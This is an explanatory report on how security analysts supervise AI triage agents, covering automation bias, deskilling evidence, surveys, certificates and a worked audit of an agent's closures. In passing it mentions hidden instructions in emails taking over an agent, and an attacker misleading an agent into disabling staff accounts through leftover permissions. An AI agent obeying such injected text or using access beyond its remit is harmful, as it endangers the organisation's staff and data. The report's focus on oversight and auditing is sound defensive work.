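Suppose analysts who see the AI's verdicts took a course and became as suspicious of emails as the analysts in the phishing trial who saw no verdicts. The table shows, based on the trial's rates, how much time colleagues would spend on false alarms for each extra attack caught, if each false alarm took 15 minutes to clear.

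| Cases that the AI called harmless | Attacks among them | Extra false alarms per extra attack found | Extra hours per extra attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phishing trial's queue | 1 in 20 | 14 | 3 |
| An agent that dismissed about 1,000 alerts | 7 in 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| The earlier example of 10,000 alerts | 1 in 9,791 | 7,100 | 1,800 |

The same course could be worthwhile in the first case and impractical in the last. Where attacks are that rare, training is worthwhile only if it makes analysts better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, or if they apply their extra suspicion to a small group of risky alerts. An experiment that tests people only on wrong verdicts can't show whether training improved their judgment or just made them more suspicious.

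Analysts may also forget their training if the AI's mistakes are rare, since they could go for weeks without noticing one. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct advice and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. A SOC could refresh the training by placing seeded cases in the live queue, as described earlier, but the experiments here don't show how often analysts would need them. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of people working with AI, calls for research that follows such teams over time in real settings.

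### When the evidence can lie

The flight students knew their gauges were always correct, so anyone who looked at them would see at once when the aid was wrong. In the second court-case experiment, the witness statements all pointed clearly to one verdict. These experiments therefore mostly tested whether people used the evidence in front of them.

Analysts also have to check an AI's claims, and sometimes one search is enough, as when it shows that the AI has invented a web address. But an intruder can choose file names, imitate a nightly backup or work through a stolen account, so a single record may seem to support the AI's mistake. The results would carry over to such cases only if trainees also learned which records an attacker could have influenced and compared several records, which none of these experiments taught.

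Intruders can also exploit predictable checking. If analysts learn that their AI is unreliable on backups and reliable on remote logins, they will check the logins less, and an intruder who finds this out has a reason to use remote logins. A SOC can reduce the risk by always checking a few random cases of every kind, even where the AI has a good record.

### When the AI changes

In the experiments by Skitka, by Agudo and colleagues, and by Kupfer and colleagues, the software stayed the same throughout. A SOC's supplier might update its software several times a year, and each update can remove old mistakes and introduce new ones.

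General habits, such as asking where an indicator came from, should stay useful after an AI tool is updated, but knowledge of its specific weaknesses may become outdated. Suppose analysts have learned to reject their agent's claims that a destination is new because the agent, like the one in the backup case, searches too few days of logs. If an update extends the search to 90 days and the claims are now usually right, analysts who haven't heard about the change will keep rejecting them, as they were trained to.

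The SOC could keep a set of past cases with known answers and run each new version of the AI on them. This takes little of the analysts' time and would show which lessons are out of date. The set would need new cases regularly to test how the AI handles recent attacks.

### When the queue is long

The briefing helped the flight students even under some pressure, since they had to steer while they monitored, which is encouraging. But the pressure in a SOC comes from the number of cases and the time each one takes, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. When Rosbach and colleagues limited the pathologists' time, the pathologists relied more on the AI. They didn't accept wrong estimates more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on software more or less.

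An official or analyst who has handled hundreds of cases in a month may also behave differently from a volunteer who judges nine in an experiment. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, software that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, whereas most participants in the experiment refused to confirm a wrong assessment. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3.2% covers correct assessments as well as wrong ones.

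Deciding first is the hardest method to keep up under a heavy workload, because investigating every ticket before reading the AI's report would use up most of the time the AI saves. A SOC could limit the method to alerts from its most important servers and a random sample of the rest. If an analyst who handles 30 tickets a day investigated one in ten this way, at 15 minutes each, the three investigations would take about 45 minutes a day. The SOC could also use them to track how often the analyst and the AI disagree.

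## Do analysts lose skill, or never gain it, when AI does the routine work?

Investigating a few tickets a day before reading the AI's report would also keep an analyst in practice. People who work in SOCs fear that experienced analysts might otherwise lose skills they stop using, which medical researchers call deskilling. They also fear that beginners might never gain those skills, because beginners used to learn the job by doing triage.

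The two claims need different tests. To show that experienced analysts lose skill, a researcher would test the same people without AI before the tool is introduced and again some months later. To show that beginners gain less skill, the researcher would compare recruits trained with AI to recruits trained without it, testing both groups without AI. A SOC's ordinary statistics can't show either effect, because cases can be closed on time whether or not the analyst could have closed them alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on how people build skill with AI, compares the software to a scaffold that holds up the work whether or not the person has the skill, so a difference in skill appears only when the scaffold is removed.

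The same paper argues that losing a routine skill matters because the AI tool is sometimes unavailable or wrong, and a SOC needs its analysts most then. If AI were always available and reliable, the loss would do little harm.

### What SOC staff say

*Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) describes how junior analysts traditionally learned. They worked through the same phishing message dozens of times and wrote up the same kind of case at the end of the shift, until they knew normal activity well enough to notice when something was abnormal. AI tools now do much of this repetitive work.

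Zorz reported on a survey by Swimlane, which sells software for automating security operations. In August and September 2026, Swimlane polled 500 security workers and leaders in the United States and Britain, all at organisations that already use AI. The table paraphrases the survey's questions and combines figures from two other news reports, Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, and TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*.

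| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | AI helps them develop their skills | 62% |
| Skills | AI limits their ability to build skills | 24% |
| Job satisfaction | AI has improved it | 88% |
| Checking | Confident of spotting an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation | 92% |
| Career path | New specialised roles in AI oversight | 41% |
| Career path | Higher requirements for entry-level roles | 37% |
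| Career path | Fewer chances for juniors to gain experience | 10% |
| Career path | Largely unchanged | 1% |

Muncaster's headline reflects the view of the 24%, although more than twice as many people reported the opposite. Among those who said AI helped their skills, 92% were more satisfied with their jobs, and so were 91% of those who said it held them back. Managers therefore can't treat job satisfaction as evidence that staff are learning.

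The four answers about careers add up to 89%, which suggests that each person could choose only one. Someone who expected both new oversight jobs and a harder way into the profession would have had to choose between them. Only a tenth chose the answer closest to the idea that analysts are losing their apprenticeship.

A vendor's survey of opinions doesn't measure skill or hiring. People can't easily know how much they would have learned without the tool, and nobody tested them. The 92% who trusted themselves to catch a bad recommendation may be overconfident, since analysts who saw the agent's verdicts in the phishing trial failed to catch nearly half of its seeded misses. The sample also mixed managers with practitioners, so some of the answers about learning may come from people who don't triage alerts. The two groups differed in how they saw their AI deployment, with 74% of leaders describing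 it as extensive, compared with 49% of practitioners.

ISC2 (2026), a professional body that sells security certificates, asked a similar question of 856 professionals who use AI. Of these, 37% said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% said it had not. In their own work, 35% were spending less of their time on hands-on tasks, 32% more and 33% about the same. The respondents work in many kinds of security job, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Swimlane's.

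Both surveys asked people who already have jobs. If the apprenticeship is disappearing, many of the people affected were never hired, so neither survey could include them. Job advertisements give more direct evidence about this group. According to Cisco, postings with senior titles grew by 65% in the six months to March 2026, while postings with junior titles grew by 5.9%. If there had been 100 of each at the start, there would be 165 senior and 106 junior postings at the end, and the junior share would have fallen from 50% to 39% even though the number of junior postings rose.

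Reports of job cuts are less consistent. SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) describes a SANS survey of more than 900 security leaders and personnel staff, in which only 39% reported no AI-related reductions in roles. Entry-level analysts were affected most often, at 32%. Pogorelec's *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (2026) reports cuts at both levels. Such cuts can leave fewer beginners learning on the job, but these figures don't measure the skill of those who are hired.

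### Lost instincts or new expertise

Livingston (2026), in the TechTarget article *Is AI dulling skills — or creating smarter cybersecurity professionals?*, asks experts whether newcomers may fail to build the instincts the work needs or may develop new kinds of expertise with AI.

Balozian, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, the outline of a conference panel, that AI may remove the entry-level tasks through which people develop judgement, intuition and a sense of context. Goldfarb (2026), in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, worries that whole security teams could lose the critical thinking and clear communication they need when there is no playbook to follow. Both concerns are plausible, and the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed also said that constant use of AI weakens people's ability to check its output. However, none of these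 sources measured the effects they describe.

Vendors tend to be optimistic. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Will Forge the Next Generation of Cybersecurity Talent* predicts that automating routine tasks will raise demand for people with human skills. That prediction doesn't explain how a beginner would acquire the skills employers will want.

A better argument is that AI can give beginners better cases to practise on. At the rates in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, a beginner who spent 1,000 hours reading only the AI's leads would see more than 170 real attacks, compared with four when working by hand, provided the SOC had enough alerts. The other leads would be harmless activity that looks suspicious, which is harder to judge and probably more instructive than the average alert. However, the beginner would not see the ordinary activity that the detector never flags, and so might form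 a distorted idea of what is normal.

This argument applies to software that only sorts alerts, but not to an agent that also investigates them, because beginners then read finished reports and get no practice choosing the next search. A SOC training recruits could let the AI filter their queue but show the agent's reports only to its other analysts.

*Chess Masters, Fable, and the Path to More Effective Cybersecurity* (Meier, 2026) compares security with chess, where nobody wanted to ban computers after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Chess players now train with programs that are far stronger than any human and can show them the better move at once. A SOC's agent, by contrast, makes mistakes that a beginner can't recognise, and analysts often never learn whether a ticket was closed correctly. The comparison fits a cyber range, where the trainer knows what happened, much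 better than a live queue.

### Doctors working without the software again

The most direct measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

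*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software. Doctors there still did some procedures without it, so the study compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

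In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, so this is evidence that existing skill can be lost, not that beginners fail to gain it.

The study was not randomised, and the review points out that a general trend, the season or a change in the kind of patient could explain the fall. The last of these seems a serious possibility, because once a centre has the software, its staff may choose which patients go without it. If they saved it for people at higher risk, the unassisted procedures would find fewer adenomas even if no doctor had lost any skill. The effect remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but the adjustment could include only factors that the centres had recorded. The test was also short, at three months, and took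 place in only one country.

The review found no other study that measured skill loss directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a trial that used Norway's national endoscopy register, also describes the evidence on both skill improvement and skill loss as scarce.

Colonoscopy resembles triage in that the doctor watches a long stream of mostly normal material for something that matters, while software points at parts of it. But endoscopists find an adenoma in roughly one procedure in four, and a laboratory can confirm what it was, whereas analysts see far fewer real attacks and rarely get such confirmation. An endoscopist using the software still carries out the whole examination, while an analyst with an agent may not investigate at all, so any loss of skill could be larger. On the other hand, spotting a growth on video is a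 visual skill, and the skill of reasoning through logs may fade more slowly.

A SOC could run a fairer version of the study by replaying attacks and comparing the share its analysts escalate without AI, before it deploys the agent and six months afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth, from 80% to 64%, the SOC would need about 120 replayed attacks in each period, and more if a few analysts judged most of them.

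### Learning with AI and being tested without it

Evidence about beginners comes mostly from outside security. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of that research, finds that people in randomised trials reliably do better work while they have an AI's help, but this doesn't show that they are learning. The largest datasets contain millions of records of people using AI but no measure of what they learned, while the experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants at most.

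*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then could ask an AI for help at a randomly varied cost, and then worked alone again. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by people who had not. Their speed with the AI also made them look more capable than they were without it.

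The 11% gap doesn't show that using the AI harmed participants, because they chose whether to ask it for help, and those who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask. If those participants were already 11% slower in the first phase, the AI did them no harm. Only the price of help was assigned at random, so a fair comparison would be between everyone offered cheap help and everyone offered expensive help, whether or not they used it. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates starting ability from later improvement, and they are suitably cautious in describing AI use as associated with differences in improvement.

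Unlike triage, puzzles of this kind have one right answer, take seconds, and need no knowledge of an organisation. But a SOC that judges a recruit by tickets closed with an agent's help will likewise tend to overestimate the recruit's ability, and will discover the mistake when the agent fails.

The evidence that AI speeds up learning in SOCs has the same flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance and ContextBuddy studies, for example, both measured gains in people who had the software's help at the time. A recruit who starts every investigation from an AI's draft may be useful within days, which benefits a short-staffed SOC, but the recruit could be learning a great deal or almost nothing.

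Competence can be measured, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points to tutoring software, which records each step a student takes and uses those steps to estimate which skills the student has. Researchers have used such records to find which kinds of conversation with a tutor are associated with faster learning. No published study appears to have done this for analysts learning triage alongside an AI. A study could give recruits the three-month version of the skills test by Radu and colleagues, with the AI switched off, and then have them judge a set of AI reports containing deliberately planted errors. Recruits who trained with AI might do worse on the first test and better on the second, and a SOC would want to know that before deciding how to train the next group.

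### Four remedies and their evidence

In *The AI Shortcut Cybersecurity Leaders Should Avoid*, Kjoelen (2026) urges security leaders to balance automation with hands-on training. Few people would disagree, but the practical proposals have had very little testing.

| Remedy | Closest existing evidence | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Regular shifts without AI | The Polish endoscopists' unassisted procedures | Detection, which fell |
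| AI that questions the trainee before answering | An AI tutor in a 15-week security course | Challenges completed, with no comparison group |
| Reviewing closed cases | AI feedback for therapy students | Students' own ratings |
| Rotation between jobs | One security company's account | Staff turnover |

Working some shifts without AI is the obvious way to keep skills from fading through disuse, and it may reduce output only slightly. If a ticket takes 15 minutes by hand and 9 minutes with an assistant, an analyst can close 30 tickets by hand or 50 with the assistant in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. Working without AI on one shift in ten would then cut the total over ten shifts from 500 tickets to 480, a loss of 4%. The loss is much greater where an agent closes most cases alone, since the analyst would be redoing work that nobody needs.

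Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish study, doctors each did an average of about 34 procedures without AI in the three months after the software arrived, so if their skill did decline, it declined despite that practice. More practice might have prevented the decline, or less might have made it worse, but nobody has compared different amounts. Beginners working a shift without AI also need someone to tell them which tickets they got wrong.

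An AI tool could ask trainees what they expect to find and which log they would open next before it shows its own result. The tutor that Tompkins and colleagues studied worked roughly like this, but every student had it, so the study can't show what the questions added. The experiments in which people decided before seeing an AI's answer are more rigorous, but they tested accuracy in a single session, not whether anyone learned to do the work. Time pressure is the most likely obstacle, because busy analysts will want to skip the questions. In a SANS survey, 60% of respondents named lack of time as their greatest barrier to training.

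Some SOCs already review closed cases, though for a purpose other than training. PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity* reports that Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos recommends looking back at an agent's completed investigations, above all in the first 90 to 180 days. That period suits a manager who wants to know whether the agent is reliable, but recruits keep arriving after it ends, so reviews meant for training would have to continue. Training reviews would also differ in that the trainee would investigate the case from the raw logs before opening the agent's report, and a senior analyst would go through the points where the trainee's findings and the report differ.

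A trial with student therapists suggests that such a discussion should be specific. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practised on a simulated client for five weeks. After each practice, the trial randomised whether they got AI feedback and whether they then reflected on the whole session or on particular remarks they had made. On a seven-point scale of how useful the practice was for learning, general reflection without feedback scored 4.61. Feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks scored 1.29 points higher (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). Neither feature alone clearly raised the score.

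Students gave this rating after only 91 of the 171 practices, and those who found a practice useless may have been the ones who didn't rate it. The rating also doesn't measure skill, and students' self-ratings were a poor guide to learning in the EduSOC classes. Still, the result favours asking a trainee why they stopped at a seven-day search over asking how they felt the case went.

Rotation moves analysts out of triage before boredom or habit sets in. In Help Net Security's *Building a SOC team that stays means giving analysts a career path* (2026), Doron Davidson of the security company CyberProof describes routes into threat hunting, writing detection rules, forensic work and consulting. He reports that 8% to 16% of staff leave, and that none have left in 18 months where AI agents do the investigating. These figures come from a vendor and measure departures, not skill. A SOC might keep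 more staff by making the work pleasant without making anyone better at it. Only 24% of employers in the SANS survey had well-defined and clearly communicated career paths, so few are close to offering such routes.

Davidson also expects two roles, operator and expert, to replace the three tiers, and considers a scenario in which agents resolve nearly 99.9% of cases alone in 2027. People would then handle about 10 cases in every 10,000, which is too few to learn from. Recruits used to learn through triage, which the SOC needed done anyway. If an agent closes the tickets, recruits' practice becomes an added expense, and since Tier 1 analysts often leave within a year, the employer may pay to train people who then work elsewhere.

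## How are courses and certificates changing?

Employers who don't want to pay to train analysts who may then leave can hire people who already hold a certificate. The main certificate bodies have been adding AI to their exams, but a certificate that mentions AI could mean that the holder can write prompts, defend a chatbot against attackers or catch a wrong AI verdict. Most of the new teaching covers writing prompts and defending chatbots.

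### Three aims behind similar titles

Three kinds of course teach different skills for working with, for example, an AI agent that sorts reported emails. A course on using AI in security work teaches people to build the agent or get useful answers from it. A course on protecting AI systems teaches them to stop a hidden instruction in an email from taking over the agent. A course on supervising AI teaches them to decide whether the agent was right to call an email harmless.

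GIAC, a certification body linked to SANS, sells separate certificates for the first two aims. The ten objectives of its AI Security Automation Engineer exam (GASAE) cover subjects such as simulated attacks and automated responses in the cloud, but none mentions checking what an AI produces. In an endorsement published by GIAC, two instructors write, "The market isn't looking for observers—it's looking for builders." GIAC's AI Security Platform Security certificate (GAIPS) covers securing AI applications and is intended for people including software developers, engineers and auditors.

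A SOC may need both kinds of people, but neither skill is the same as judging an AI verdict.

### What the main offers cover

The table covers offers that an analyst might consider. CompTIA and INE, like GIAC and ISC2, sell security certificates.

| Offer | Date | Intended learner | Part on checking AI output | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAI+ (CompTIA's *SecAI+*) | Launched 17 February 2026 | People with 3–4 years in IT, including about 2 in security | Scattered items; none of 15 objectives is devoted to it | Up to 60 questions, multiple-choice and practical |
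| CySA+ V4 (CompTIA's *CySA+ V4*) | Launched 23 June 2026 | Analysts with about 4 years' experience | None named; one of 15 objectives is about AI | Up to 85 questions, multiple-choice and practical |
| Certified in Cybersecurity, CC (ISC2 (2026)) | Launched August 2022, new outline 1 September 2026 | Newcomers | Part of one of five domains | Computer test that adapts to the candidate |
| GSOC (GIAC) | Current pass mark covers exam versions since August 2021 | Analysts, investigators, SOC managers | One of nine objectives; two more concern AI agents | 75 questions, without GIAC's hands-on lab format |
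| GASAE (GIAC) | Current pass mark covers exam versions since April 2026 | Analysts and engineers who automate security work | None of ten objectives | 82 questions, with hands-on tasks in a lab |
| eSOC (INE's *eSOC Certification*) | Launched 3 March 2026 | Tier 1 analysts | Part of one of six topics | INE describes it as practical |

GSOC comes closest to the third aim. Three of its objectives cover integrating AI into an analyst's work "while verifying AI-generated output", judging how an agent uses its tools and what risks that brings, and configuring agents and managing their behaviour. The other objectives, such as log analysis and network traffic, cover most of the security knowledge an analyst needs to test an AI's claims.

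A pass is still weak evidence of skill in verification. GIAC publishes no weights for the nine objectives, but if they count equally, about eight of the 75 questions concern the objective that mentions verification. The pass mark is 67%, or 51 questions, so a candidate who got all eight wrong would pass by answering 51 of the other 67 correctly. A separate minimum score for verification would prevent this.

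Both CompTIA exams give AI supervision less space. The SecAI+ objectives (CompTIA, 2025) assign 40% of the exam to securing AI systems, 24% to AI-assisted security, 19% to governance and 17% to basic concepts. Supervision is spread across objectives, with human oversight listed as a design principle in one and auditing an AI's accuracy included in another.

A third SecAI+ objective lists overreliance and hallucinations (invented facts) among attacks on AI systems, alongside data poisoning and model theft. It then lists eight controls that a candidate might suggest, including encryption, rate limits and access controls. Encryption would not stop an analyst from believing a wrong verdict, and none of the eight controls is a person checking the output, although CompTIA notes that its lists are not exhaustive.

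CySA+ is the more natural choice for a working analyst. Its AI objective requires candidates to "summarize concepts", whereas other objectives begin "Given a scenario" and require them to analyse evidence or use a tool. CompTIA's (2025) draft exam objectives list hallucinations, leaked data, poisoned models and malicious prompts as risks of AI, and log analysis and incident investigation as uses. The draft doesn't cover how to check AI output, so the exam may not test whether candidates can spot facts that a model has invented.

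ISC2 (2026) expects candidates for its entry-level CC certificate to handle the output of automated systems and to tell a routine automatic block from an event that needs a person. That is a supervisory skill, though a narrow one, and the rest of the AI material is mostly about threats, permissions and safe use of chatbots. The same guidance explains how AI fits into all nine ISC2 exams. The CISSP and SSCP outlines took effect in 2024, so the guidance partly interprets existing outlines to include AI.

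INE's announcement of its eSOC certificate is more specific. According to INE (2026), analysts learn to validate AI-written summaries, recognise incomplete or biased output, and check that the underlying records support each finding. This is close to the checking in the backup case, and the certificate is for Tier 1 analysts, who are the most likely to need it. However, the description comes from the seller and doesn't include the number of exam tasks with a wrong summary.

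### Learning to verify in class

Courses have changed faster than exams. SANS's *SEC450 SOC Analyst Training* (2025) advertised 22 hands-on labs. Six were new, and only one of those had AI in its title, "AI use in the SOC", though SANS had also added AI tasks to some others. The syllabus in SANS's *SEC450* now has 19 labs, eight of them with AI or agents in their titles. SANS has also renamed the course from "Blue Team Fundamentals" to "AI-Enabled Security Operations".

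Only one of the eight, "AI Output Verification" on the first of five days, is named for checking output. Another assesses the risks of an AI-assisted workflow. The other six are about prompting, gathering evidence with agents, and building tools, though they may include some checking that their titles don't mention. The course as a whole teaches students to separate observed facts from assumptions and from an AI's inferences.

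It also teaches analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst writes down several explanations and looks for evidence against each. In the stolen-password case, the explanations would be a backup, a theft, and a theft hidden behind a backup. An analyst who had written down the third would have had a reason to compare the volumes.

SANS's page for its GSOC preparation course does not yet reflect the new exam objectives that GIAC has published. It still matches the course's five parts to older GSOC topics, such as "Blue Team Defense Concepts", none of which mentions AI. Students who plan their revision from the page could miss the AI part of the exam.

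A second SANS course contains the most precise exercise in supervision. Bergman explains in *SEC501 Major Update* that students receive a handoff, the report one analyst passes to the next, written with AI help. They have to check every important claim against the record it cites before acting on the report. Students also investigate a change made by an AI agent's account to find out whether anyone authorised it.

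Checking the cited record would expose an invented web address or a misread log, but not a search that was too short, as in the backup case. Students on the course also document missing records, but this helps only if they think to ask what a longer search would show.

Even a well-trained analyst may return to a workplace with no rules for using these skills. In its 2025 survey of security operations centres (SOCs), SANS found that 40% used AI or machine-learning tools without defining them as part of operations, and 42% used them with no customisation. An analyst in such a SOC may not know which outputs need checking or how long to spend on them.

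These courses and certificates devote less of their AI teaching to supervision than to either of the other two aims. However, the log analysis in GSOC and the alert triage in eSOC also train analysts for supervision, so counting only lessons with AI in the title would understate their preparation. The main gap is practice with verdicts that may be right or wrong.

### University programmes

In *Cybersecurity education in the AI era*, Geller (2026) reports that AI security has become a popular new university subject, though it is still less common than ordinary cybersecurity or general AI courses. Geller adds that many of the weaknesses AI exploits are old, so the established basics are still worth teaching.

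The colleges' announcements describe goals more than syllabuses. In July 2026, Campus' *Two-Year College Built for Gen Z Launches Cybersecurity Program* (2026) announced a cybersecurity concentration that includes a course on "AI in Cybersecurity". The course covers how AI tools are changing threat detection and incident response, and students practise on simulations that include AI-assisted detection. This training seems to be mainly about using AI rather than supervising it. The programme also prepares students for CySA+, whose AI objective requires only a summary.

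Miami Dade College's stated aims are closer to supervision. In the Community Newspapers opinion article *In an AI World, Cybersecurity Requires Human Judgment*, the college's representative argues that students should be able to explain why they trust a finding and recognise when to investigate further. Students practise on realistic attacks in the college's cyber range. The article doesn't describe an exercise in which an AI is wrong, but a lecturer could easily add one.

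Enrolment figures are a poor guide to what students learn. Thubron's *Move over, computer science* cites a New York Times report that more than 3,000 students had enrolled in a new college of AI and cybersecurity at the University of South Florida. That figure covers both subjects, and a student could take many AI courses without learning to read a firewall log. Thubron also reports concern that some AI graduates lack networking basics, which analysts need to dispute an AI's account of network traffic.

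### Laws and workforce rules

Employers may also train staff because a law or a contract requires it. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act required organisations that supplied or used AI systems to do their best to ensure that the staff operating them understood AI well enough. This literacy duty applied beyond high-risk systems, so it would have covered an assistant that summarises alerts, but it didn't prescribe a course or certificate.

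The human oversight duty applied only to systems that the Act classed as high-risk. Their overseers needed suitable competence and training, and the system's design had to help them stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems included safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, but the Act's introductory text excluded components used solely for cybersecurity from this category. An ordinary SOC tool therefore probably fell outside the oversight duty, though a tool that an employer also used to evaluate its staff might not have. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so employers should check the current wording and dates of both duties before planning training around them.

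SecAI+ covers the Act in an objective on summarising how compliance rules affect businesses. Studying the oversight duty for the exam does not in itself teach a candidate how to oversee an AI tool.

The US Department of Defense's 8140 rules set the qualifications people need for its cyber jobs, based on the job rather than the tools they use. CompTIA says CySA+ meets these requirements, so the certificate can help someone qualify for defence work even though only one of its 15 objectives concerns AI. GIAC designs its new certificates to support mapping to the same jobs, which is a weaker claim than approval. Approval can create demand for a certificate, but it is not evidence that holders catch an AI's mistakes.

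### How to tell whether a certificate works

A certificate could identify people who already have a skill, or preparing for it could teach the skill. These two claims need different evidence, because an exam may identify skilled people well without teaching anyone anything.

Certificate bodies mainly offer evidence about how they develop their exams. ISC2 uses job task analysis, in which experts and practitioners work out what the job involves and base the exam on it. GIAC sets its pass marks with what it calls a standard-setting study. An accreditation body reviews CySA+ against an international standard for certifying people. These procedures, which the certificate bodies run or pay for, make it more likely that an exam covers relevant topics and has a reasonable pass mark, but they don't show that people with high scores do the job better.

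To show that, researchers would give the exam to working analysts and compare their scores with how well they judge AI verdicts at work. Managers' ratings would be a weak measure, since managers rarely learn about missed attacks. Seeded cases in the live queue would be better, but each analyst would see only a few. Suppose the true correlation between exam scores and skill at catching errors is 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. With five seeded errors per analyst, and answers as alike as assumed earlier, the measured correlation would shrink to about 0.3. The study would then need about 85 analysts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, compared with 47 if researchers could measure the skill perfectly.

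The study should also include analysts who failed the exam. If a SOC hires only people who passed, its analysts' scores will be close together and the exam will seem less informative than it is.

Testing whether the preparation teaches anything requires a comparison group. Certified analysts may do better because they already had more experience, especially if the exam recommends several years of it. An employer could randomly assign analysts to two groups and give one the course first, as in the trial proposed earlier for cyber range exercises. While the second group waits, it should spend the same number of hours on something useful, such as investigating the SOC's own past cases, because any 30 hours of practice might otherwise explain a gain. By the earlier calculation, such a trial would need just over 30 analysts in each group.

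INE says that eSOC gives employers a clear signal that candidates have validated Tier 1 skills, but its announcement includes neither kind of evidence. The SANS, GIAC, CompTIA and ISC2 course and exam descriptions discussed here also don't compare the later work of people who took the courses or exams with that of people who didn't.

Multiple-choice questions can test some supervision, for instance by having candidates compare a log with an AI summary and pick the claim the log doesn't support. But candidates then know from the question that something is wrong. They also have little time, with an average of just under two minutes per question on CySA+ and one minute on SecAI+ if they receive the maximum number of questions.

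A longer test might resemble an existing exam. TryHackMe's *Exam Format and Timings* describes 80 multiple-choice questions followed by two simulated SOC scenarios of up to two hours each. An examiner could add AI reports to those scenarios. If the reports covered 40 alerts and gave wrong verdicts on eight, and candidates had to catch at least six of those errors, someone who catches half of such errors on average would pass 14% of the time, and someone who catches 80% would fail 20% of the time. Four hours of practical work would therefore give useful evidence, but not enough to decide who may close cases alone.

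### Keeping up with the tools

Any evidence that a certificate works would also go out of date. According to ISC2 (2026), the September 2026 outline for CC was the first major update since the certificate launched in August 2022, although ISC2 had regularly revised individual questions. ISC2 describes a three-year cycle for refreshing its exams, but this update came after four years. CompTIA expects to retire the first version of SecAI+ about three years after launch. A supplier may change a SOC's AI agent many times in that period.

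Exams can't cover every product, so it is better for them to test general habits, such as tracing a claim to a record, and for each SOC to teach its analysts the weaknesses of the tools it uses.

My Next Move's *Certification* lists GSOC as renewable every four years, with options besides an exam, and taking SEC450 earns 30 credits towards renewal. An analyst who passed in 2022 and renewed with credits in 2026 could therefore hold a valid GSOC until 2030 without facing an exam question about AI agents. Employers should ask applicants with a GSOC when they last sat the exam.

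## What does an AI security auditor do, and who decides that one is qualified?

An AI security auditor examines an AI system's security and controls, and the evidence for them, against a stated standard or law. A control is anything meant to prevent or catch mistakes, such as a rule that a person must approve the isolation of a server. An employer can ask an analyst for a certificate, but a customer or regulator needs a different kind of evidence, which the auditor produces, to judge whether the employer's AI tool is safe to rely on.

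An AI security auditor reviews a sample of past decisions weeks or months after they were made, tests whether the controls worked over the whole period, and reports to someone outside the SOC. An analyst who supervises an AI tool judges one lead at a time, while there is still time to act on it, and can reject a verdict simply because the evidence is weak. To report a failure, the auditor has to name the requirement that the tool or its users did not meet, so the choice of standard largely determines what the audit can find.

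### An audit of an AI triage tool

Suppose the engineering firm from the backup case later lets its AI agent close low-risk alerts without waiting for a person. Over three months, the agent closes 10,000 alerts as harmless. A large customer asks for an independent audit before it sends the firm any more confidential drawings. The firm and the auditor agree to use the firm's own written AI policy as the standard for the audit.

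California's new law on AI auditors, printed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives a useful outline for an audit report. The auditor must state the audit's scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, suitable remedies for deficiencies, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and the audit's limitations, including gaps in evidence or access. The auditor then signs and dates the report.

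The auditor first sets the scope, which covers the agent's version, the three months and the 10,000 closures. The detector that raises the alerts is out of scope, so the audit can't find an intrusion that never raised an alert, and the auditor has to state that limitation in the report.

The auditor next checks access rights. In Mint's *Audit firms rewire to meet bot book-keepers, data deluge*, Vishal Divadkar, head of audit at the Indian firm MSKA & Associates, said of finance software, "We need to audit the bot identity as if it were a user." The same approach suits a security agent. The policy allows the firm's agent to read logs and close tickets, but its permissions list shows that it can also disable staff accounts, a right left over from a trial. The agent has never used this right, but the auditor still reports it as a finding, because an attacker who misled the agent could make it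 lock people out.

The auditor then checks whether the logs are complete. The ticket system lists 10,000 closures and the agent's log lists 9,940. The missing 60 all date from a weekend when the log storage was full. For another 40 closures, the auditor tries to work out from the log which searches the agent ran and why it closed the case. A log that held only the final verdict would fail this test, because the auditor could not tell a one-week search from a 90-day one.

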